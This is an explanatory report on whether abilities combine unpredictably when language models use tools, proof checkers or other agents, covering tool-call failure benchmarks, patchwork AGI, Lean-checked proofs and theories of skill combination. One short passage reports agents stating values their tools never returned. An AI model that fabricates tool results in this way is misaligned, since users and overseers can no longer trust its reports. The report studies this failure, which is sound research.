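# Whether AI capabilities combine unpredictably when a language model uses specialised systems

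## How a language model hands work to another system

A language model is a neural network trained mainly on text. It outputs text, which can include instructions to other software. A model that multiplies badly can send the problem to a calculator, and one that plays mediocre chess can send the position to a chess engine. Programs like these, which are strong in only one domain, are specialised systems. Other examples are proof checkers and protein-structure predictors. A language model joined to specialised systems, or to other language models, forms a composite system, and each part is a component.

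Developers can test every component separately, but how well those tests predict what the whole system will do depends a good deal on what passes between the components.

### One tool call, step by step

A tool call is a structured request that a language model writes and another program carries out. The model then receives the result as text or data. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains the process with a question about the weather in Paris.

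The developer's application first sends the model the user's question and a list of available tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description of its purpose, and the inputs it accepts. Here the list has one entry, `get_weather`, which takes a location. The list is in a format used in the model's training and becomes part of the model's input, so a long list uses up space that the task may need. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn.

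The model then generates its output, which may be an answer. Today's weather is not in any training data, so the useful output here is a call that names `get_weather` and gives Paris as the location. The call is only a request, and no weather has been looked up yet. *How tool use works*, the equivalent guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states that the model never runs anything on its own. The application reads the request and runs ordinary code to carry it out. The model has access to the tool's description beforehand and the result afterwards, but not to the code.

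In OpenAI's example, the result is 25 degrees Celsius, with a label that links it to the call. The application adds the labelled result to the earlier text and runs the model again on the tool list, question, call and result. The model then writes that it is 25 degrees in Paris. It could instead write another call, and the application would repeat the process.

An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it acts, receives the result and chooses the next action. One request can lead to several calls. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for help preparing for a meeting, which may require calls to a calendar, a messaging service, an email account and a document store.

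### Where the hand-off fails

A system can give wrong answers even when its tool works perfectly, because the language model may pass the tool the wrong input. In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to read arithmetic questions and pass the numbers and the operation to a calculator. The calculator made no mistakes, so every wrong answer came from what the model had passed to it. After training on single-digit sums only, the system added nine-digit numbers without error, while GPT-3, a large language model of the time, got about a quarter of four-digit additions right without a calculator. But when the team trained the system on questions written in digits and tested it on questions with the numbers spelled out as words, accuracy fell to about 16%.

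Each step of the call has its own way of going wrong. The model may not call a tool at all, may pick the wrong one, may send it bad input, or may misread the result. Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, measured how often each happens. They ran 20 models on 1,000 tasks with real tools. A task offered between 6 and 37 tools, of which it needed between 2 and 8, and its wording named none of them. The best model passed 82.2% of the tasks. An automated classifier then assigned a main cause to each of roughly 6,900 failures:

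| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| No tool called | 10.5% |
| Wrong tool | 9.0% |
| Malformed input | 6.9% |
| Result misread | 7.6% |
| Stopped too early | 18.7% |
| Task misunderstood | 15.1% |
| Results wrongly combined | 12.0% |

The top four rows, which cover failures in the call itself, make up only about a third of the total. In most of the other failures, the model stopped before it had everything it needed, misunderstood the task, or combined the results wrongly. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and the shares were already shifting among the models in the test. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 hardly ever stopped too early, but wrongly combined results accounted for 20% and 25% of their failures.

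OpenAI's o3 Pro was a leading model on mathematics and coding tests, but it had one of the weaker results here, passing only 44.5% of the tasks. Its standing on those separate tests did not predict this result. In 40% of its failures, it had called no tool. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) divides such failures into runs where the model never identifies a suitable tool and runs where it names the right tool but does not call it. The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) similarly reports that models are fairly good at choosing a function for a single request, but much worse at deciding whether to call anything or at keeping track over many steps.

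*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested what models do after a tool returns a result. In 750 tasks, the tool returned a value that contradicted what a model had probably memorised, so the final answer showed which of the two the model had used. The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its value 86% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B called the tool but ignored its value in 30% of the tasks. In another 250 tasks that needed no tool, Llama-3.1-70B still called one 78% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size, never did. The tasks were short and the tools were simulated, but such a wide gap between models of similar size is hard to explain by scale. Skill at using tools seems to be a separate ability that developers have to test for.

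*FAMA* (2026) traces many misreadings of tool results to long, loosely structured output such as verbose logs, where the agent fails to pick out the right value even though it is present. When tools fail, some return an error message, while others report success but return an empty or corrupted result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studies agents that state values their tools never returned, and finds that whether the tool reported its failure accounted for almost all of the variation in fabrication.

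### From routers to a common protocol

The calculator in Karpas and colleagues' system was one of several expert modules. A router, itself a small neural network, sent each request to one of these modules, or to the general language model if none fitted. Less than a year later, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained the language model to make the choice itself. They had a model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the resulting text. On one set of arithmetic problems the trained model scored 40.4%, against 14.8% with its calls switched off and 14.0% for GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger. The trained model could not feed the output of one tool into another. Connecting a model to each new data source also still took custom code. In November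 2024 Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered an open standard to replace that code. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now looks after the standard, according to TFiR's *Model Context Protocol Goes Stateless for Enterprise AI*. By July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, and in August ChatGPT users triggered 98 times as many tool calls through the protocol as in January.

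The tools of 2026 include large scientific models. In *AI for Biologists*, Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026) describe agents that call biological models as part of longer analyses. One such model, AlphaFold, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, which an agent cannot do without AlphaFold or something like it. They consider it unclear how an agent should choose the right model for a task or interpret its output. A structure prediction is harder to interpret than a number from a weather service because it is reliable for some proteins and not for others. An agent that does not know the difference may base later steps of its analysis on a bad prediction.

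### Tools, teams and skills inside one model

Abilities can combine through tool use, inside a single model, or among several agents. When a model uses a tool, a tester can inspect the message between them and can usually run the tool separately on the same input. Inside a single model, a tester has no such message to inspect. For example, a model that reads French and does long division may still fail a division problem set in French, with no message between the two skills to examine. Agents working together do exchange messages, but each one's output depends on what the others have written, so it is harder to hold one side fixed. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), an economic model of firms made up of people and AI agents, lists the usual problems of such teams: agents that work at cross purposes, context lost in hand-offs, and checks that do not work.

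The language model and the systems it uses are not cleanly separated. One of Toolformer's tools, a question-answering system, was itself a language model. Training on tool calls also changed the model's own skills. With tool calls switched off, Toolformer still scored 14.8% on the arithmetic problems, compared with 7.5% for the model it started from. Schick and colleagues suspect that the many worked examples of calculator use had taught it some arithmetic. A developer who had tested only the original model would therefore have underestimated this component's score, even before connecting the calculator.

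### What "unpredictable" can mean

People who call a combination unpredictable may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the result was *unforeseen*, in the sense that nobody predicted it. This claim is the easiest to establish and the least informative, since perhaps nobody tried to predict it.

They may mean that it was *unpredictable from the parts*: someone who had only the separate scores of every component could not have worked out the result. This depends on the scores as much as on the system, because more detailed scores might have made the result predictable.

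Or they may mean that it was *unpredictable from similar combinations*, so that even testing, for example, the same tool with a smaller model would not have helped to predict it. This claim is much stronger. If it held widely, testers would have to test every combination separately.

A finding can be unpredictable from tests of a system's separate parts but predictable from results with smaller models. Schick and colleagues gave the same tools to models of five sizes. Below about 775 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the tools made little difference, apart from a Wikipedia search that was easy to use. From that size upwards, they helped a great deal. The calculator was equally good throughout, so its score could not have predicted this threshold, and the models' unaided arithmetic scores probably could not have either. But the benefits at 775 million and 1.6 billion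 parameters gave good reason to expect that the next model up, at 6.7 billion, would benefit too, and it did.

### Four baselines

Whether a combination's result is surprising depends on what was expected. The baseline is the result expected from the separate scores of the parts under a stated rule, and synergy is performance above that baseline. The rule has to be stated because changing it can change whether the same result counts as synergy.

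In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, people with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.35 standard deviations. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls it augmentation when the combination beats the unaided person, and synergy when it beats both partners. A company that has only measured augmentation may be paying for a team that does worse than its software would alone.

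Four baselines cover most of the arguments about language models, and one invented example can be used to compare them. In a set of 100 problems, half are algebra and half are geometry. A language model solves 45 of the algebra problems and 15 of the geometry problems, for a total of 60. A specialised geometry system solves 5 of the algebra problems and 45 of the geometry problems, for a total of 50.

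| Baseline | What it assumes | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Best part | The better component does everything and the other adds nothing | 60 |
| Weakest part | Every problem needs both components, and the stronger one fails only where the weaker one does | 50 |
| Product of success rates | Every problem needs both components, and they fail independently (0.6 × 0.5) | 30 |
| Complementarity | Each problem goes to the component that is stronger in that subject | 90 |

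Suppose the combined system solves 70. It shows synergy because it solves 10 more than the best part alone, but it falls 20 short of the complementarity benchmark. Someone who knew only the totals, 60 and 50, might find 70 surprising, but the scores by subject would give them reason to look for a fault in the routing.

Two components are complementary when one is strong where the other is weak, so that together they can do what neither can do alone. This helps only if the work can be divided between them. If both components must get every problem right, the same mismatch lowers the expected score. Multiplying their success rates within each subject gives an expected score of 18, whereas multiplying their overall success rates gives 30. This is a severe form of the weakest-link effect, in which performance on a combined task tends to be near or below performance on the weakest skill it needs.

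Real tasks often mix the rules. In the calculator system of Karpas and colleagues, every question needed both components and the calculator was always right, so under the product rule the system's accuracy equals the model's accuracy in passing on the question. Imas and colleagues use a softer version of the weakest-part rule, an average that a low skill lowers but not all the way to the minimum. On their scale, a good coder who writes badly and a good writer who codes badly each score 1.8 alone, and the pair scores 5.

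Most of the dispute over composite systems is about which of these baselines to compare a result with, and how much testing of similar systems the forecaster may draw on. One view is that combinations produce abilities and failures that no component's score reveals, so people find them only by building and testing the whole system. Schneier and Sanders (2023) expressed this view early, in *Nervous About ChatGPT?*, when they wrote that a model with even simple tools would be far more powerful than the tools themselves. The other view is that most apparent surprises come from a known strength filling a known gap, and that a suitable baseline and a few tests of similar combinations are enough to forecast them.

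## The case that combinations bring surprises

People who expect surprises from composite systems usually start from the fact that most published scores measure how well one model does a whole task alone. A component that fails most tasks alone gets a low score, even if it has the skill that another component lacks. People who rely on these scores will therefore tend to underestimate what the components can do together.

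### A coder, a writer and the harmonic mean

The coder and the writer in the economic model of Imas and colleagues are an example of this. Every worker in the model, human or AI, has one number for coding and one for writing. The coder has (9, 1) and the writer has (1, 9). The firm's product needs both skills, and the average that the model uses to combine them is the harmonic mean:

$$L = \frac{2}{1/y_1 + 1/y_2}$$

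For the coder this gives 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and the writer gets the same. To score a team, the model first averages its members' skills and then applies the formula. A coder and a writer average (5, 5), so their competence is 2 / (1/5 + 1/5) = 5, nearly three times what either scores alone. Imas and colleagues call this *mosaic intelligence*. The gain comes entirely from the difference between the two workers, since two coders average (9, 1) and still score 1.8.

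The effect on output is just as large. In the example, six coders in one firm and six writers in another produce 59.5 units in total. The same twelve people, with the same skills, produce 165.3 units in total when they work in two mixed firms.

Someone who had the four skill numbers and the formula could have calculated this gain in advance. The surprise comes from judging each worker separately, by a single score that doesn't show which skill is weak. Suppose a third worker has 1.8 in both skills. This worker has the same score as the writer, but pairing the third worker with the coder gives a competence of only about 2.2. An employer who saw only the individual scores would not know which of the two to pair with the coder.

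The forecaster also needs the right formula. The harmonic mean belongs to a family of averages that differ in how heavily they penalise a weak skill, and the predicted gain depends on which of them fits the task:

| Rule for combining the two skills | Coder alone | Coder with writer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (a strength fully makes up for a weakness) | 5 | 5 | None |
| Geometric mean | 3 | 5 | 1.7 times |
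| Harmonic mean | 1.8 | 5 | 2.8 times |
| Minimum (only the weaker skill counts) | 1 | 5 | 5 times |

Imas and colleagues assume the harmonic mean in their illustration. For a real job, someone has to find out which rule applies. A forecaster who knows every skill but not the rule cannot tell whether a pairing will achieve nothing or multiply competence by five. This uncertainty is a better argument for surprise than the gain itself, because it remains even when testers have measured every component in detail.

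The example also includes coordinators, who score 1 in both coding and writing. These are the lowest scores in the economy, but coordinators are better than the specialists at helping others work together. When a coordinator joins a mixed firm of six specialists, the firm's output rises from about 83 to 91, even though its average coding and writing skills fall. Testing the coordinator alone could not have measured this contribution, since there would have been nobody to coordinate. The same problem may arise with a language model whose main job is to divide up and assign work.

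### Too many combinations to test

Suppose a company has tested 100 tools separately and now wants to test them together. There are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. At one minute per test, the pairs would take about three and a half days, the groups of three almost four months, and the groups of four over seven years. Testing the different orders in which a model could call the tools would take even longer, and a new version of the model could make all the results out of date.

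Real systems can already combine tools in millions of ways. At the largest numbers in Bandi and colleagues' benchmark, there are about 38.6 million ways to choose 8 tools from 37. The model's developer also does not control which tools are combined. Under a shared protocol, a user can connect a calendar, a payment service and a document store that no one has tested together.

But an untested combination may still be predictable. A calculator, a weather service and a chess engine produce almost nothing the others can use, and the same is probably true of most groups of three from a long list of tools. If tools affected one another only in pairs, testing all 4,950 pairs would also show how every group of three behaves.

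The counting argument matters most for conjunctive dependencies, which are abilities that appear only when two or more other abilities are present. An agent that can search for flights, read a calendar and make payments can book a trip on a free weekend. It can't if it lacks any one of the three, so a tester who tried only pairs would record three failures. But a person reading the full list of tools would guess at once that the agent could book the trip. There are too many combinations for anyone to test them all, but their number doesn't measure how many of the untested ones would surprise a person who had thought about them.

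### Who does the work of joining?

Two well-matched components can't work together until something connects them, and researchers have disagreed about how hard it is to connect them. One such exchange took place after Meta published its Cicero system in November 2022.

Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Over 40 online games it scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Noam Brown, one of its developers, told a reporter that when he started in 2019 he expected success to take a decade, according to USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*.

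Cicero combines a strategy engine with a language model. One model, trained on human games, uses the state of the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player will do. A planning program uses these predictions to choose Cicero's moves, and a small language model writes messages that fit the plan. Filters then remove messages that are inconsistent or reveal too much. The planner updates its choice of moves after every message.

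In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter thought Cicero should change the minds of people who believed that combining several systems, each superhuman in its own domain, could not produce a more general agent. The commenter saw Cicero as a set of crudely combined machine-learning models that compensated for one another's weaknesses and did something impressive.

Another participant was not persuaded. They said it was not clear that any of Cicero's parts was superhuman, and that connecting parts on a diagram does not make them work together, because somebody still has to do a lot of work to integrate them. An analysis in Communications of the ACM supports this point, describing Cicero as heavily structured before any training began, with an architecture its designers built specifically for the game.

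The sceptic made one exception for connecting GPT-3 to a Python interpreter and a search tool, arguing that GPT-3 was already a generalist and the tools merely extended it. The first commenter replied that language models could therefore connect narrow modules to one another, which made the original objection harder to maintain.

By the end, the two agreed on more than they had at the start, including that narrow modules need something general to connect them. In Cicero's case, Meta's researchers had worked out most of the connections in advance, for a single game. In a modern tool call, the language model works out many more of them itself.

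Combinations are harder to foresee when a language model connects the systems, because it does so while it is running, in response to whatever a user has asked for. Engineers who build a connection by hand know that it exists and can test it before release.

Cicero is a weaker example of a surprise than Brown's forecast suggests, though. In June 2020, another participant in the discussion had written that Diplomacy with full negotiation could not be much harder than the simpler versions, given how fast language models were improving. One of the people who built Cicero did not foresee its success, but an outsider who followed the trend in one component had more or less expected it.

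### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

If language models can connect tools on request, they can also connect to other agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) build on this to make a much larger claim, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. They call this possibility *patchwork AGI*, and define AGI as a general-purpose system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will arrive as a single system.

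The argument begins with the uneven abilities of individual models, which can solve a doctoral-level problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Developers also give their agents different tools and control programs. A control program that suits one field often makes an agent worse in others, so agents specialise. Cost also encourages specialisation, because few customers will pay for the most capable model when a cheaper specialist is good enough.

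Once these specialists can find and contact one another, each can pass a task to whichever agent does it best. They can also break up tasks that none of them can do alone, or buy skills they lack. If the network eventually handles a wide enough range of tasks, it is generally intelligent even though no single agent in it is.

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the process with a financial report. Agent A plans the work and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A writes up the results. None of the four could have produced the report alone. This is ordinary division of labour, and anyone who knew what the four agents could do might have predicted it. For the hypothesis to hold, many such arrangements would have to add up to general ability without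 anyone having designed the whole, which is much harder to predict.

Shared protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, a similar standard that connects agents to one another, make that more plausible. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of these standards may contribute as much to general capability as improvements in the agents' own skills. If so, a network could become more capable even if none of its agents improved, and testing each agent separately would not reveal the change. The network could also improve suddenly if someone introduced a better orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work and assigns it.

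The expense and trouble of putting agents to work, such as connecting them to existing software and reorganising a business around them, could delay all this. While these transaction costs are high, the network of agents will remain sparse. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to the spread of electricity and information technology. Firms first had to spend heavily on reorganisation, so measured productivity fell before it rose, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. If common standards brought the cost of connection close to zero, the network could grow faster than anyone could put safeguards in place.

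Use of the Model Context Protocol has grown very quickly, which suggests that connecting a model to a tool has become easy. This growth is weaker evidence about agents that delegate to other agents, because a model calling a calendar tool is much simpler than a market in which agents buy one another's skills.

It would also be hard to tell whether patchwork AGI existed. Tomašev and colleagues would look for a network that routinely solves tasks no single member can solve, across a broad range of subjects. They would let the network include people, as long as they do narrow jobs and the agents set the goals. They concede that including people arguably makes the idea trivial, since a system that can ask a human expert for help can already do a great deal.

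*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that, after AGI, groups of specialised agents could have abilities "far superior to the mere sum of their parts". This is not independent support, since both papers come from Google DeepMind and share an author. Genewein and colleagues are also more cautious about the present, writing that specialisation in today's groups of agents is often superficial because the members may be the same general model with different instructions. Such groups often gain efficiency by working in parallel, which is useful but is not mosaic intelligence. The paper leaves open whether a group of identical models can gain anything more. The harmonic-mean example suggests a reason to doubt it, since copies of the same coder all have the same weakness.

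Agent teams still fail often in tests, and teamwork may have contributed little to the biggest recent successes. Imas and colleagues cite a September 2026 interview in which Brown, the Cicero developer, attributed less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents. He gave most of the credit to single agents that can work for a long time. If single models keep gaining the abilities they lack, combining them with specialised systems will add less.

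### Language models and proof checkers

Mathematics in 2026 provides a possible example of a combination that did what neither part could alone. Lean is a programming language in which people and language models can write proofs for a computer to check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small core program, the kernel, tests each step against basic rules of logic. Lean and a language model are complementary, in the terms of this report, because the model can come up with an argument but makes mistakes, while Lean catches invalid steps but has to be given the argument.

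On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed the proof the next day.

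Hardly anyone had expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that any of the problems then unsolved would be solved by the end of the year.

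Lean was essential to *establishing* the result. No person could check 17 million lines from a fallible model, so without Lean mathematicians would have had no way to know whether the argument was right. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to make sure that the statement means what mathematicians intend. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described adding a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib.

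How much Lean helped to *find* the proof is far less clear, and two other projects from 2026 point in different directions.

In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the function's relevant zeros lie where the hypothesis places them, and Claude raised this to 67.2% by combining several existing lines of research. In its first attempt, Claude tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. In the second, about 60 copies of Claude worked for a day and a half, wrote hundreds of Python scripts, ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Claude produced the Lean version only after it had the result, so Lean confirmed the result but did not lead to it. The copies and the Python scripts may well have helped, but the second attempt also went much deeper than the first, so comparing the two cannot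 show how much was due to the copies and scripts and how much to the extra effort.

The other project used Lean more actively. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents translated the known proof of the theorem into Lean in about eleven days. The agents divided the proof into small statements on a shared platform. When the platform accepted a proof of a statement, it recorded that proof, and other agents could build on the result. The finished proof used 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code.

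Even here, the agents had to do some of the checking themselves. When Lean rejects a proof, the rejection does not show whether the statement is false or the agent has just not found the right argument. Agents therefore usually reviewed a statement before others tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. The pace was hard to predict even from inside the project. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three more weeks for a major part of the argument, but they finished it that evening. The project shows that a checker can help agents build a very long proof, but because the mathematics was already known, it provides little evidence about whether a checker helps them discover a new one.

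The work on the Riemann hypothesis may have combined both uses of Lean. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, choosing directions while Claude proposed and developed arguments. *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that his list of mathematical steps ends on 16 November, four days before the release. The Fermat team needed eleven days to write 13 million lines of Lean. Unless Claude wrote several times faster for Alpöge, it probably began writing the 17 million lines before the last mathematical steps were finished. Lean could then have exposed errors early enough to change the argument. However, this is an inference from dates and file sizes, and Alpöge's public timeline does not show how often a rejection by Lean changed the direction of the search.

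Discovery and formal checking can also be entirely separate. Quanta Magazine describes another AI-assisted result by Alpöge, a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. Boris Alexeev at OpenAI formally proved a version of the statement, and mathematicians have only begun to work out how that proof relates to Alpöge's.

Lean could already check proofs before 2026, but language models had become much better at mathematics. The forecasters may therefore have been wrong about the models more than about the combination. To test this, someone would have to give the same model the same unsolved problems with and without Lean and count the successes. Published successes are a poor substitute for that comparison. In August OpenAI released ten mathematical results with Lean versions, and each result had cost less than $2,000 to find. Willison (2026) pointed out that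 OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. Without that number, nobody can calculate how often the combination works or how much of its success depends on Lean.

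## The case that combinations can be foreseen

People who expect few surprises accept that a language model with a proof checker can do things that neither could do alone, but they think someone with the right measurements could have predicted this. They cite a theory of how skills combine inside a model, a pattern in test scores, and an explanation of why steady progress can look sudden. Researchers developed all three for single models, so applying them to a model with tools takes an extra step.

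### From single skills to groups of skills

The theory, from Arora and Goyal's *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), starts from the observation that understanding a text usually takes several skills at once. In one example, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". To understand this, a reader has to work out who "they" are, follow the word "because", and know something about councils and demonstrations.

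Arora and Goyal picture language as a huge collection of short texts. Understanding each text requires a fixed number of skills, chosen at random from a long list. To test understanding, they imagine adding multiple-choice questions to the texts, such as "Who feared violence?" A model's competence at a skill is roughly the share of these questions it answers correctly in texts that require the skill. A wrong answer counts against every skill the text requires, because the theory provides no way to identify which one failed.

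Arora and Goyal next link competence to training. A language model learns by predicting the next word, and its prediction loss is high when it gave the actual next word a low probability. Some loss is unavoidable, since several words could often come next. They assume that the rest, the excess loss, closely tracks the model's errors on the added questions. The unavoidable part makes up most of the total and never shrinks, so a small fall in total loss can mean a large fall in errors. They also rely on a scaling law, a formula that researchers have fitted to many training runs. Under this formula, using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training text roughly halves the excess loss.

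A model that makes few errors could in principle make them all on the same skills. Random mixing limits this, because any large set of failed texts must involve many different skills. Suppose a model fails one text in ten and each text needs eight skills. Arora and Goyal's basic formula then guarantees that at least 80% of skills have a failure rate of at most about 31%. The guarantee is loose, but it holds whichever texts the model fails.

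To get from single skills to pairs, they join the texts two by two at random and count a joined text as failed if the model fails either half. A model that fails 10% of single texts fails at most 20% of joined ones. If its loss halves, it fails about 5% of single texts and at most 10% of joined ones, which was its original failure rate on single texts. A joined text contains random pairs of skills, just as a single text contains random skills, so the original guarantee now applies to pairs. Each further halving of the loss doubles the size of the group:

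| Parameters and training text | Training compute | Skills the model can combine as well as it first used one |
|---|---|---|
| Starting size | Starting amount | 1 |
| 10 times each | About 100 times | 2 |
| 100 times each | About 10,000 times | 4 |
| 1,000 times each | About 1 million times | 8 |

Competence at combining skills therefore rises with scale much as competence at single skills does, but later. It also extends to combinations the model has never seen. 10,000 basic skills can form about 10<sup>32</sup> sequences of eight, far more than 10 trillion words of training text could cover.

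The guarantee is a minimum, and Arora and Goyal note that real models may improve faster. So the theory gives a reason to expect combined skills to appear, but they may appear sooner than a forecaster expects.

### Skills that rarely meet

The most important assumption here is random mixing, which is least plausible for skills from distant fields. Many texts require both arithmetic and an understanding of causes, but very few require both maritime law and protein chemistry.

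Arora and Goyal partly allow for this by dividing language into clusters, such as news, science and code, and mixing skills at random only within each cluster. But they cannot predict how quickly the loss falls in any one cluster, and their guarantee does not cover pairings that appear in no cluster. Within a cluster, it covers most combinations, weighted by how common they are, so the exceptions could include nearly all the rare ones. It also covers only text that resembles the training data. Tests such as SKILL-MIX, in which models must combine randomly chosen skills, are a better guide to unusual pairings than the theory.

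Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, present a related theory with a less reassuring conclusion. They treat two skills as linked once the skills have appeared together often enough in a model's training text. They also assume that links carry over, so a model that can combine law with statistics, and statistics with chemistry, can also combine law with chemistry. The model could therefore combine distant skills even if no training text contains both.

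It also produces a threshold at an average of one link per skill. Below that, the skills form only small, separate groups. Above it, one large group begins to form, and at an average of two links this group contains about 80% of all skills. A small increase in training text near the threshold can therefore connect a great many pairs at once. When a task mixes easy and advanced skills, the rise is more gradual, sometimes with flat stretches between jumps. A forecast extrapolated from a flat stretch would be badly wrong if another jump came just after it.

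Both theories describe skills inside one model, but they can also apply to tools, because writing a request to a calculator and reading the answer are skills with text. A model that has seen many such exchanges should get better at combining these skills with others as it grows. Using a new tool with an unfamiliar format is more like a rare pairing of skills, and neither theory is much help in predicting how well a model will handle those.

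### One number for many tests

The second reason to expect regularity is that models that do well on one benchmark, a standard test developers use to compare models, usually do well on others, even when the subjects look unrelated. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.

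Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the structure behind these correlations. The analysis uses benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. If a model was run with several settings, the analysis keeps its best score. Many scores are missing, so the analysis estimates each missing score from the five most similar cases. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models, then further sums that capture the remaining variation.

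The first component accounted for about half the variation. All its listed weights were positive and fairly similar, so it works as a measure of general capability. The second component, which was only borderline significant, gave high weights to tests where a model operates a computer or works through office tasks, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. A colleague recognised this pattern as typical of Claude. Five Claude models had the highest scores on this component, and GPT-5 had the lowest.

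Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so improving it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers invest in all of them. The second component is some evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had invested heavily in coding agents and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. Claude's later work on the Riemann hypothesis shows that this weakness did not last, but it doesn't show whether the improvement required separate investment.

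In a deep world, a forecaster could use one general score to predict a lot about how well a model will handle an unfamiliar tool. In a contingent world, tool use might improve only when developers train for it, so the forecaster would need a separate score for tool use.

Other analyses also find one large factor, though its size varies. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Part of this may come from comparing models of different ages. New models beat old ones at almost everything, so a comparison that runs from GPT-2 to a model from 2025 will show high correlations whatever the cause. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to remove the effect of age from the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. The main factor's share of the variation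 the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but there was too little data to be sure that it fell at all.

The main factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. The first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, so this is weak evidence at best.

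Zhu also ran a test closer to forecasting, predicting models' scores on one benchmark from their scores on the other eleven. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools. For these four, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation. Three factors explained 81%, so distinguishing a model's separate strengths helped a little, though this advantage disappeared under some prediction methods. The test was easier than a real forecast because the other work-like benchmarks were still available as predictors.

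Such averages can still mislead about a particular pair of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which gives a method for placing many models on one capability scale, accepts that a single number cannot fully describe a model, since one may be better at coding and another at image tasks.

A general factor also doesn't measure specialised systems. A chess engine can't attempt a coding test, so it can't be scored on the same scale. The factor can help to forecast the language model's part of the work, such as understanding the task and using the result. For teams of only language models, a strong general factor suggests modest gains, since the best member will tend to be best at everything and the others will have little to add.

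### When steady progress looks sudden

In 2022, researchers described what they called emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones have. On some tasks, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tasks.

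Consider a task with ten steps, where a single mistake ruins the result. If the model has the same chance *p* of getting each step right, and a mistake on one step doesn't affect the others, its chance of finishing the task is *p*<sup>10</sup>:

| Success per step | Average number of mistakes | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

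When the model's success rate per step rises from 0.5 to 0.8, it finishes only a few more tasks, despite being much better at each step. The rise from 0.8 to 0.99 is smaller, but it increases the chance of finishing a task by almost 0.8. The limited size of a test makes this jump look even sharper. At 0.5 per step, a model would probably finish none of 100 tasks, and a tester might conclude that it had no ability.

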